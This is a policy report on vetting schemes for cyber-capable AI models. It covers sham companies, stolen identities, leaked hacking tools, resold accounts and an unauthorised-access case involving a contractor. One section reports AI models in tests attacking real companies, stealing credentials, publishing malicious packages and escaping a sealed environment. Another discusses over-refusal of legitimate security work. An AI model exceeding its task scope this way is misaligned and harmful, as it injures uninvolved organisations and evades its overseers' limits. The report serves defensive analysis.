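The retention exemption covers only internal use, and Anthropic requires retention for products that give clients the benefits of Defense Access. A bank with an exemption can test its own network without Anthropic keeping the results, but a firm it hires to run the same test can't rely on the bank's exemption. The bank should ask about retention before signing the contract, because the firm may otherwise have to choose between its promise of confidentiality to the bank and its promise to Anthropic.

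OpenAI's partner programme lets partners build approved abilities into products with limited functions and selected outputs, or offer managed services in which their own trained staff operate the model. Partners include large consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and specialist testers such as NCC Group and SpecterOps. OpenAI says the safeguards "can include" identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. A client can't tell from that wording which safeguards a particular partner has agreed to.

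Under both companies' rules, access stays with the firm. The developer relies on the firm to have permission for its tests, and the firm has to make sure that its client is entitled to give that permission. A dishonest client could claim to own a competitor's server and order a penetration test of it. Even if the firm's staff were certified, screened and honest, they would be carrying out an attack. A careful firm therefore confirms who controls each system before testing it, for example by asking the client to place an agreed file on the server. This is better evidence of authorisation than anything the developer receives, and the developer could require the firm to keep that evidence.

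## How trust-based access fails

AI access programmes are less than a year old, and few of their failures have become public. Employers, software makers and sellers of hacking tools have vetted people for much longer, and their checks have failed in several ways. Sometimes the culprit is a properly vetted professional, as Peter Williams was. More often an outsider invents a company, poses as a real person, or gets access from someone who has already passed the check.

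### Sham companies

FIN7, a criminal gang that stole payment-card data from American restaurants and shops, ran its own security company to recruit hackers. US prosecutors said in 2018 that the company, Combi Security, claimed to have headquarters in Russia and Israel and to sell penetration tests. Its website listed several of the gang's victims as clients.

In 2021 researchers at Gemini Advisory, a firm that studies online fraud, exposed a second FIN7 company, Bastion Secure, which had copied much of its website from a real security firm. One of the researchers' sources took a job there and received tools that matched ones FIN7 had used. The company then gave the source access to a business's network, without any document showing that the business had agreed to a test.

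These companies deceived job applicants, but a gang could use the same kind of front to apply for access to an AI model. It might meet Anthropic's requirement for certified testers with real certificates, by hiring testers who think the company is real. A reviewer is most likely to catch a fake by checking its evidence of a recent job. If a reviewer had phoned the clients listed on Combi Security's website, using numbers found elsewhere, the clients would probably have said they had never hired the company.

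Criminals have reportedly used sham companies to buy restricted software. Brute Ratel is a program that helps a red team control the computers it has broken into without alerting security software. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, sold it only to companies he had verified. IT World Canada reported that buyers had to confirm a business email address before receiving a licence. In SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*, Vitali Kremez, who ran the security firm AdvIntel, said former members of the Conti ransomware gang had created fake American companies to pass the check.

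A working email address shows that somebody controls a domain name, which costs a few dollars. The licence cost $2,500, which is little to a gang that hopes for a ransom of millions. Nayak could have checked more carefully, since the tool had only 350 customers, according to iTnews' *Threat actors abuse penetration testing tool for attacks*. Calling a reference for each customer, at half an hour per call, would have taken about 175 hours.

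### Workers with borrowed identities

In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise scams, said it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The worker used an American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 held four video interviews and ran a background check, which came back clean because it examined the American's record. The company's security software detected the worker loading malware soon after the new laptop arrived, and KnowBe4 says it lost no data.

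Such workers often rely on a "laptop farm", a house where an accomplice keeps employers' laptops running so that they can control them from abroad. Christina Chapman ran one in Arizona. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. In 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

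An AI developer could admit such a worker without making a mistake of its own. If a bank has unknowingly hired a North Korean tester, it can truthfully attest that it ran a background check, then add the tester to its approved red team. Rules about company devices and approved network addresses wouldn't help much, because the tester's laptop belongs to the bank and connects from an American house.

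An employer has a better chance than an AI developer of noticing a false identity. It can ask a new tester to collect the laptop in person and show an original identity document. KnowBe4 later listed a delivery address different from the worker's supposed home as a warning sign. Developers could also ask for an in-person check of everyone with access to their most dangerous tier, which at Anthropic is at most 25 people per organisation.

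### Claude Mythos Preview and a contractor

Anthropic picked about 50 organisations to receive Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but outsiders seem to have reached it through a different company, a contractor that tests Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. The table draws on two accounts that quote both sides: The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

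| Question | Anthropic's statement | Bloomberg's report |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders get in? | It was investigating a report that they had | Yes, a handful of people from a private online forum |
| When? | No date | On 7 April, the day of the announcement, and regularly afterwards |
| How? | The report concerned a supplier's systems | With the help of a forum member who worked for the contractor |
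| What did they use it for? | No comment | Tasks unrelated to cybersecurity |
| How far did the access go? | No evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond the supplier | The source claimed access to other unreleased models too |

The group gave reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it could use the model. The only evidence for the claim about other models is the source's own statement. The group's apparent restraint is not very reassuring, because it reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection, according to SiliconANGLE.

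The group reportedly combined the contractor's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI, to work out how Anthropic names the web addresses of its models. It then guessed the new model's address. If that account is right, the group used the contractor's credentials to reach a model that the contractor's employee had no reason to share with anyone, and Anthropic's selection of trustworthy organisations did not prevent it.

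Guessing a model's address should not be enough to gain access to it. The server can check whether each person has permission to use each model, and refuse everyone else. A developer can also give a supplier's staff separate credentials for each assignment that expire when it ends. Monitoring could have raised an alarm the first time someone used a supplier's account to run a restricted model for unassigned work. Instead, the access came to light two weeks later because somebody talked to a journalist.

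In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, called a leak "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of everyone else. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is

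1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This comes to about 5% for 500 people and 39% for 5,000. Limiting the number of users per organisation therefore reduces the risk even if each user is no more honest. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but gave no evidence beyond the ease of this leak.

OpenAI doesn't let approved partners pass their access on to clients, which also leaves fewer organisations to watch. But OpenAI then depends more heavily on each partner's staff and suppliers.

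### Early warnings that reached attackers

Since 2008 Microsoft has used its Active Protections Program to tell selected security companies about flaws in its software shortly before it releases the patches. The companies, which sign a confidentiality agreement, can then update their products to block attacks as soon as the flaws become public. Like an exploit, this information is dual-use, since a description that helps a company detect an attack also helps someone carry one out.

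In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within days, code that triggered the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognised test data in the code from his confidential report. Microsoft had shared details of the flaw before the patch with security firms in its Active Protections Program. It concluded that one member, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its non-disclosure agreement, and expelled the firm.

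The second case is less certain. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft had told members of the programme about the flaws during the two weeks before it released its first patches on 8 July, and it traced the earliest attempted attacks to 7 July. The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one. Other people also had a reason to look for the flaws, because a researcher had shown at a public hacking contest in May that such an attack was possible.

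Microsoft responded in August 2025 by no longer giving working proof-of-concept code in advance to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members would instead get a written description when the patch came out. The change was sensible even without proof of a leak, because an honest company may still have to obey its government. It also shows why Anthropic used to list the legal environment among its reasons for refusing an applicant.

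The 2012 leak was traceable only because it happened to contain Auriemma's data. A company that shares sensitive material can make leaks traceable by giving each recipient a slightly different version. This would make a careless leak easy to trace and might deter others, but it wouldn't stop a recipient who rewrites the material.

### Hacking tools that escaped their buyers

Cobalt Strike has the longest record of any restricted hacking tool discussed here. Red teams have used it since 2012 to imitate an intruder already inside a network. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) says that Fortra, the company that sells it, vets buyers stringently and makes them accept limits on use. Criminals avoided this vetting by stealing older versions and "cracking" them, which means disabling the licence check.

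Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike were used in destructive attacks on Costa Rica's government and Ireland's health service. Microsoft also found groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using them. Criminals have spread ransomware with cracked copies, and Microsoft connects those ransomware families to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Hospitals cancelled procedures and delivered chemotherapy late. The figure counts attacks by those families, so it doesn't show that Cobalt Strike was used in all of them, or that the attacks would have failed without it.

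Brute Ratel leaked in stages. Nayak said that an aggrieved employee had leaked a licence, and SOCRadar says the leaker worked for one of his customers. Nayak could revoke that licence, but he could do much less after 13 September 2022, when somebody uploaded a complete copy of the program to VirusTotal, a website where people check files for malware. According to *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (BushidoToken, 2022), criminals soon shared a cracked version on Russian- and English-language forums. Nayak blamed another security company for the upload, but BushidoToken calls that accusation unfounded and disproven.

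SANS noted at the time that anyone could bypass the licence check. Gangs no longer needed fake companies to get the tool, and better vetting of new buyers would no longer have kept it from them. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes an intruder whose tools included Brute Ratel and Cobalt Strike during nearly two months inside one victim's network.

Enforcement against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike began in earnest on 31 March 2023. An American court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and an association of healthcare organisations to disrupt the servers that criminals used to control them. Police in several countries joined in. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) gives these results:

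| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised copies seen in use | Down 80% in two years |
| Malicious domains seized | More than 200 |
| Network addresses reported in a police operation of July 2024 | 690 in 27 countries, of which providers took down 593 (86%) |
| Average time from detection to takedown | Less than one week in the United States, less than two weeks worldwide |

Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) is less encouraging. The company tracks servers used to control hacked computers, and Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of those it linked to attack tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. It attributes the lower share partly to a slight decline in Cobalt Strike servers and partly to tracking more tools.

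These findings can both be true. Fortra counted unauthorised copies from 2023 to early 2025, while Recorded Future compared 2025 with 2024 and did not count licensed users separately. Most of the 80% fall could have happened before 2025. But Fortra sells Cobalt Strike and published the percentage without the underlying counts. The enforcement probably reduced abuse a good deal, but it did not end it. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) still lists Cobalt Strike among the ten most common malware families.

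Unlike Fortra and Nayak, AI developers run their models on servers they control, so a customer never holds a copy to crack, and the developer can close an account within minutes. They would lose this control if someone stole the model. Closing an account also does not remove exploits the user has already saved, which anyone can copy and pass on, as criminals did with Cobalt Strike.

### Stolen and resold accounts

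An attacker who can't pass a check may be able to buy an account from someone who did. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports an investigation by Okta, a login systems company, which found sellers offering AI access at 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price. The investigation covered ordinary AI accounts. Vetted accounts would presumably sell for more.

Some sellers hijack other people's accounts. They trick someone into installing malware, perhaps hidden in a video game, that copies API keys and session tokens from the computer. A session token is a record that a website stores in a browser to keep the user logged in. A thief who copies it can use the account without a password or a second proof of identity. Okta found thousands of unexpired tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys, in one collection of data stolen from 5,871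 infected machines in 162 countries.

Even the strictest sign-in rules offer limited protection against token theft. A physical security key stops a thief from logging in as an approved researcher, but it doesn't protect the token, which is created after the researcher has used the key. A thief with the token also gets the access that the researcher's certificates and background check helped to obtain.

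Other sellers open accounts under false names to collect free credit. Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for an AI video company's free trial, all from 251 network addresses. A service called Poison Claude gathered $100 credits from Amazon's cloud business instead of buying access directly from Anthropic. It passed its customers' prompts to Claude and returned the answers. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

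An identity check with a passport and a selfie would make it much harder to open fake accounts in bulk, but it wouldn't stop an approved user from running a small version of Poison Claude and selling answers to strangers. The developer would see a verified name on the account but wouldn't know who was asking. This also makes crimes harder to investigate, because investigators would trace the requests to the account's owner first.

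Victims often learn of a theft from their bill. One software architect was charged $25,000 for usage he hadn't authorised, and another organisation's bill came to nearly $1 million. A careful attacker who wanted only one exploit would not run up a noticeable bill. Kirk recommends spending caps, checks for tokens that suddenly appear in a new setting, and rules that accept API keys only from known network addresses. OpenAI already applies the network address rule to GPT-6 Cyber by default. Resale within a company's own network is harder to detect, although an account that handles unrelated projects around the clock is worth investigating.

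### Mistakes by the reviewer

The developer's own check can fail too. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It called the problem "our error" and apologised. It asked those users to apply again under its current rules, with no guarantee of approval. It did not publish the cause, the date or the number of accounts affected.

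The wording suggests that the faulty process had approved accounts it shouldn't have, though OpenAI doesn't say anyone misused them. The tiers would have limited any damage, because GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all advanced attack requests from Blue users. The same fault in Daybreak Red's verification could have been far more serious.

Some of the people who lost access because of someone else's mistake were probably honest defenders. A developer could treat them better by letting them keep their access for a few days while they verify again, at least if their past use raises no concern. It could find such mistakes sooner by regularly rechecking a random sample of approved accounts.

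A review that works as designed can also be too light. Graham Helton, the security researcher who later got Claude to write ransomware, registered for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 and received approval a few days later. Helton wrote that the process "wasn't exactly robust". Helton's description predates Anthropic's October tiers.

Helton's approval is also weak evidence that a criminal would have passed. Helton had an honest purpose, so the approval was correct, and an applicant can't see everything a reviewer looks up. Developers could test whether a criminal would pass by paying trusted outsiders to submit fake applications, some with forged documents and some with real documents but an implausible story. The share approved would directly measure how often the review fails, which no published figure does.

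Helton compares the programme with the checks banks make on their customers. Banks confirm who a customer is, work out what that customer's normal activity should look like, and watch risky customers more closely. By that standard, writing ransomware soon after being told not to should have prompted at least a question, but Helton doesn't report receiving one.

### Models that exceed their permission

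The failures described so far all involve the wrong people getting access or someone abusing it. But in 2026, several models attacked real organisations while working for users whose honesty nobody doubted, including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents during tests run with an outside company, Irregular. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models ran without the classifiers that screen public versions.

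- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, which shared its name with a real company's website. It attacked the real company in four separate runs, obtaining passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, believing that the registry was part of the exercise. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos used credentials stolen from it to go further into the company's systems.
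- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the attacks. Anthropic discovered the attacks in July, up to three months after they happened, when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs. It began the search after OpenAI disclosed a more serious case, which prompted the review. In that case, OpenAI's models used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of unauthorised access by one of Anthropic's models.

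Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to the first three incidents. That rate can't be applied to customers because most of the test environments were supposed to be sealed, whereas a penetration tester usually connects the model to a real network on purpose.

The UK AI Security Institute's test in July was closer to a customer's situation, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

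At first Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic has since said that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

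No certificate, background check or signed promise would have prevented any of these incidents. Vetting may even increase the risk, because users who pass get a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and trusted access programmes loosen those safeguards.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to seal the test environment by default and check the seal before each test. They should also confirm that the task is possible, since a model that can't reach its target tends to try another way. The prompt should list the systems the model may touch and state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts that may turn out to be false. A monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic,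 and end the run if the model leaves the agreed scope. In August Anthropic was preparing similar guidance for partners that use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

A penetration tester can't seal off the model completely, because it has to reach the client's systems, but can set the network to allow connections only to those systems. That would have kept Opus 4.7 away from the company whose name caused the problem. This protects better than an instruction, because it still works if the model mistakes a real system for part of an exercise, as Mythos 5 did.

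These incidents also make misuse harder to count. Suppose an attack on a hospital outside the agreed scope comes from a certified tester's account. The tester may have ordered the attack, or the model may have carried it out without being told to. A developer that doesn't read the whole record could ban an honest user and count the case as misuse by a certificate holder.

### Warning signs and remedies

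| Failure | Check defeated | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham company | Registration, website, business email | Named clients can't confirm the work | Contact clients through details found independently |
| Borrowed identity | Background check, video interview | Laptop goes to an address other than the worker's home | Check original documents in person, monitor work devices |
| Access through a supplier | Selection of trusted organisations | A supplier's account uses a restricted model without an assignment | Permission for each person and model, credentials that expire with the job |
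| Leak of confidential details | Confidentiality agreement | Attacks begin before the patch, or attack code contains confidential material | Share less detail and share it later, give each recipient a distinct version |
| Leak of a tool | Vetting of buyers, licence check | Copies on criminal forums, servers with no licensed owner | Keep the tool on the seller's servers, revoke licences, take down criminal servers |
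| Stolen account | Secure sign-in | Sudden costs, or a session that moves to a new device or network | Approved network addresses, session checks, spending caps |
| Resold account | Identity check, promise not to share | Unrelated projects at all hours | Limits on use, questions to the account's owner |
| Faulty verification | Identity check | Approved accounts with no valid check on record | Regular rechecks of a random sample |
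| Light review | Description of the work | Banned work soon after approval | Fake applications to test the review, closer monitoring of new users |
| Model exceeds its task | None, since the user is honest | Connections to systems outside the agreed scope | Network limits, explicit instructions, a monitor that can stop the run |

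## Giving access to capable people without credentials

Stricter checks would prevent some of these failures, but they would also turn away more people who are honest, including skilled defenders with no certificate, employer or client to show a reviewer.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply only for the lower tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they need a paid plan. Students usually have no employer or clients, and a small testing firm may have too few certified testers to qualify. People in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can't apply at all, and Anthropic may ban an account because it was created there.

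People outside the big companies find a large share of known software flaws. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines 177,104 flaws disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026. About 53% are credited to a person with no stated employer, 16.5% to another organisation, and 4% to the software maker's own team. For the rest, the finder is unknown.

The 53% probably overstates the work of people without credentials, because someone with a job and several certificates may be credited only by name. Many of the flaws are also in minor products, such as WordPress add-ons. But individuals also found 34% of the flaws disclosed in Glasswing firms' products before that programme began. The firms' own teams were credited with 13%, though firms often don't credit their own staff.

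Companies pay for this work, and HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025* (2025) puts total payouts for the year at $81 million. The best figures on who does it are older and come from *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), a survey of HackerOne's users. Most respondents described themselves as self-taught, 82% hacked part-time and 55% were under 25. The survey suggests that a programme built around full-time professionals would miss many of the people who report flaws. It doesn't show how many respondents lacked a certificate, because a self-taught person can still pass the OSCP exam.

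Project Glasswing offers some evidence on what happens when companies have a tool, Mythos, that outside researchers lack. After the launch in April 2026, staff at the average Glasswing firm went from finding and publishing about 4 flaws a month to 32. Mosk estimates that outsiders who had worked only on those firms' code then reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. Part of the fall may be due to an earlier trend, but the researchers seem to have moved to other software rather than given up. Nobody knows how much more they would have found with Mythos.

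### Marcus Hutchins before and after WannaCry

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a self-taught 22-year-old in England, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address before it locked a computer's files. He registered the address for about $10 to track the infections. The program shut down whenever the address answered, so registering it stopped most of the damage.

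The FBI arrested him in the United States that August. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to two charges over malware he had helped create years earlier, including Kronos, which stole banking passwords. The judge took into account that he had turned to defensive work before his arrest, and sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release.

| When | What a reviewer could have found | What Hutchins was doing |
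|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A technical blog about malware, no criminal record | Helping to create and sell Kronos |
| May 2017 | A job at a security company, respected research, no criminal record | Tracking malware for defenders |
| After July 2019 | A conviction, and years of public research | Defensive work |

A reviewer who judged Hutchins by his blog in 2014 might have given a powerful tool to someone who was selling malware. Requiring a certificate would probably have kept him out, but only because he hadn't taken an exam he might well have passed. It would probably also have kept him out in 2017, when he was one of the most useful defenders in the field. His criminal record would have been even more misleading, because it showed a conviction only after he had stopped committing the crimes.

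Identity checks and monitoring might have worked better in 2014. Hutchins's business depended on hiding his name, so he would have had good reason not to send his passport to a company that records every request. If he had applied anyway and used the model to write a password stealer, the company would have had evidence of it.

Hutchins stopped WannaCry in May 2017 by registering a web address, which didn't require a powerful tool, so the case doesn't show that refusing him access to one would have done harm.

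### Defenders' complaints and the developers' replies

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* names the time defenders lose when safeguards block legitimate work. Talos is the security research group of Cisco, which was an early participant in both Glasswing and OpenAI's programme. Most security teams were not, and Talos advises them to measure how often their models refuse requests, because an analyst whose request is refused during an attack has to do the work by hand.

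Models can refuse ordinary security work. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the 2024 models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer, and 34.3% of requests about malware analysis. After a refusal, a student can reword the request, but an automated defence system may fail.

Talos's main example is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped models attacked in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The records contained real attack commands, so the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Talos says the switch delayed the response, though the analysis still took hours instead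 of the usual days.

Hugging Face is a well-known company and could probably have passed a review. But it needed help during an attack that had spread over a weekend, and even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier would have been too slow. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an incident. It also says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

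A faster way to get access in emergencies could help. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) proposes logged access for qualified American defenders, with quick admission during a major incident. Ondrejka is an executive at Onebrief, a maker of military planning software, and acknowledges that the company has a commercial interest in the rules. He also concedes that intruders steal credentials to get access. An attacker could invent an emergency too, so a developer should confirm the incident with a third party, such as a national cybersecurity agency, and limit the temporary access to reading logs and analysing malware.

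Ondrejka also suggests measuring how long an authorised defender waits for the best available tool. Developers could publish that figure for each kind of applicant, which would show whether freelancers wait longer than banks.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its safeguards block some honest work. When it released Fable 5 in June, its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security requests might go to another model. It has since opened Defense Access to individuals, including for its Mythos models.

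OpenAI's response has helped organisations more than individuals. In the autumn, only Daybreak Red customers had reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI said it was working on extending them to Daybreak Blue users. By the end of November, it had done so only for Blue users whose organisation also had Red approval. A freelancer with Blue access was still subject to the standard safeguards.

### Whether open-weight models make vetting pointless

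Attackers can already download models with few or no safeguards. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that these models had made the dispute over restricted access irrelevant. The argument works only if open-weight models comply with attackers' requests and are about as capable as the restricted ones. If both are true, vetting does little except slow defenders down.

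Open-weight models are more likely than leading closed models to help with attacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test by Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers. In September, Scale AI gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of coaxing a model to cooperate. Another model judged whether each answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave such answers to 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1%.

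These percentages don't measure how advanced the help was. A crude but usable script and a working attack on a well-defended bank would each count as one violation. Scale has a separate score for how much closer an answer brings the user to causing harm, but the published comparison doesn't include it. Each prompt was also a single message, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as agents that write and run code, because attackers use them that way.

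The open-weight models do noticeably worse on other tests, which do measure capability. The table's exploit-writing scores come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Mosk reports, and its results for a simulated attack on a company network come from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
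| Score for writing working exploits | GLM-5.2: 21.4 | GPT-5.5: 40.7, Claude Mythos Preview: 57.2 |
| Average step reached in a simulated network attack | GLM-5.2: 11, Kimi K3: 17 | Leading US models: 28.5 |

In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests, since the testers just tried again a few times when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task. The institute cautions that its simulated networks had no active defenders, and that open-weight models might not repeat Mythos Preview's recent jump in ability.

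Restricting the strongest models still delays attackers, but probably by months rather than years. The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, but it doesn't justify continuing to vet people for abilities that anyone can get by downloading a model. A developer could review its access tiers whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, and drop the checks for work that the new model does equally well.

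The argument also weakens some complaints about refusals. If an open-weight model is good enough for attackers, a defender who has been refused can use it too, often cheaply. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Talos describes several ways for defenders to use open models. A team can buy its own hardware, which is expensive and requires specialists, or rent capacity from a company that adds no safeguards. It can also keep a commercial model for most work and send refused requests to a smaller model that it controls. Talos's most speculative idea is for all the companies in an industry to fund one shared model. They would have to agree on the rules, and they would all need the model at once during a large attack on the industry.

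### Published work and vouching

A developer that wants to give more people access to its models could judge applicants by their past work. A reviewer would read an applicant's past reports of software flaws, confirm that the applicant controls the credited account, and ask the software's owners whether the applicant reported the flaws privately and waited for a patch. Anthropic already accepts public work from in-house red teams.

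The main burden is the reviewers' time. At two hours per application, 1,000 applications would keep one person busy for about a year. Automated searches could save some of that time, but the records are incomplete. *Never Emitted* (2026) shows that GitHub collects and displays the names of people who report flaws, yet leaves those names out of the machine-readable CVE records it issues. The paper notes that for researchers with no institution, such a record is often the only lasting trace of their work. Reviewers should therefore accept a link to the page that displays the credit.

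Getting a CVE can also be difficult. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that a reproducible exploit, a detailed description or a reference to an outside advisory helps a report receive one, and that these standards may burden people with few resources. A newcomer whose model refuses to write a proof of concept may struggle to earn the credit that would qualify them for a less restricted model.

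Many capable people are newcomers. Outsiders' reports of flaws in Glasswing firms' products roughly tripled after the programme began, mostly because of people with no credits from 2024. Requiring several years of published work would exclude them. Good published work also doesn't rule out secret crime, as Hutchins's blog shows.

Vouching could help people with short track records. A university, an open-source foundation or a bug bounty platform would tell the AI developer that it knows the applicant and the purpose of the work. Feldman and colleagues proposed something similar for biologists. The developer would have little checking to do because the organisation already knows the person, but the organisation would take on work and some risk to its reputation.

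An organisation that loses nothing by vouching for the wrong person has little reason to be careful. A developer could limit how many people each organisation can sponsor, and suspend its right to sponsor if it ignores warning signs. The developer should also ask how the organisation knows the applicant, since a supervisor who has worked with someone for two years knows more about them than a platform that has only paid them. Sponsors can still be dishonest, and they tend to help people who are already well connected, which leaves out researchers who work alone.

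### Earning wider access, and an independent accreditor

Someone without a sponsor or a long record could still get access if the developer can watch how they use a limited version of the model. New users would start with defensive work on their own code or on practice machines. After some months without problems, they could write exploits for approved targets, with a limit on how much they could do. The developer would widen access in steps and could reverse any of them.

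Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 of 10,000 applicants are malicious. The developer gives every applicant limited access for a trial period, during which monitoring exposes half of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The developer then removes 10 attackers and about 100 honest people, or 10 honest people for each attacker. The certificate requirement in the earlier example stopped 14 attackers but refused about 285 honest people for each one it stopped. These figures are invented, but they show why a trial period can be the better choice even if it catches fewer attackers.

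The main weakness is that a patient attacker can behave well until the trial ends. Someone who wants a single exploit may wait three months for it, and behaving well with a weak tool doesn't prove that a person will do so with a strong one. A thief could also steal an honest user's account after it has earned wide access. Monitoring therefore has to continue after each step, which costs money and may rule out testers with confidential clients.

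An independent accreditor could save people from having to prove themselves to every developer. It would check a person's identity, past work and any complaints against them once, then issue an approval that several developers accept. Developers could report confirmed misuse to the accreditor, which could withdraw its approval, so that someone banned by one company couldn't simply move to the next.

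A shared vetting body would need money, and high fees would keep out the volunteers and small firms it was meant to help. A mistake would also spread further, because one forged approval would give access to several companies' models. The body's records would be useful only if somebody noticed misuse and reported it. Developers could begin with a cheap version that confirms identity and published work, and still decide for themselves who gets access to the most dangerous tiers.

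### Products that return only the result

Many defenders don't need to direct the model themselves. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let Claude Security, its code-scanning product, run on Mythos 5. The customer chooses which code the model searches for flaws, but never writes a prompt for it. For each flaw, the customer receives the type of weakness, ratings of its severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch before it is applied.

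This reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it. Anthropic describes the product as scanning code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into their own account. A malicious customer could scan a widely used program, get a list of its unfixed flaws, and ask an open-weight model to write the exploits. Anthropic could make this harder by asking for proof that the customer controls the original project, or by sending serious findings in public code to the project's maintainers first.

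Output-only products also can't replace a penetration tester, who has to show that an attack works against a live system. And a finding helps only if someone has time to fix the flaw, so an unpaid maintainer would probably prefer ten tested patches to a hundred more findings. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) found that the backlog of valid reports on its platform had grown by 131%, even though companies were resolving critical ones faster.

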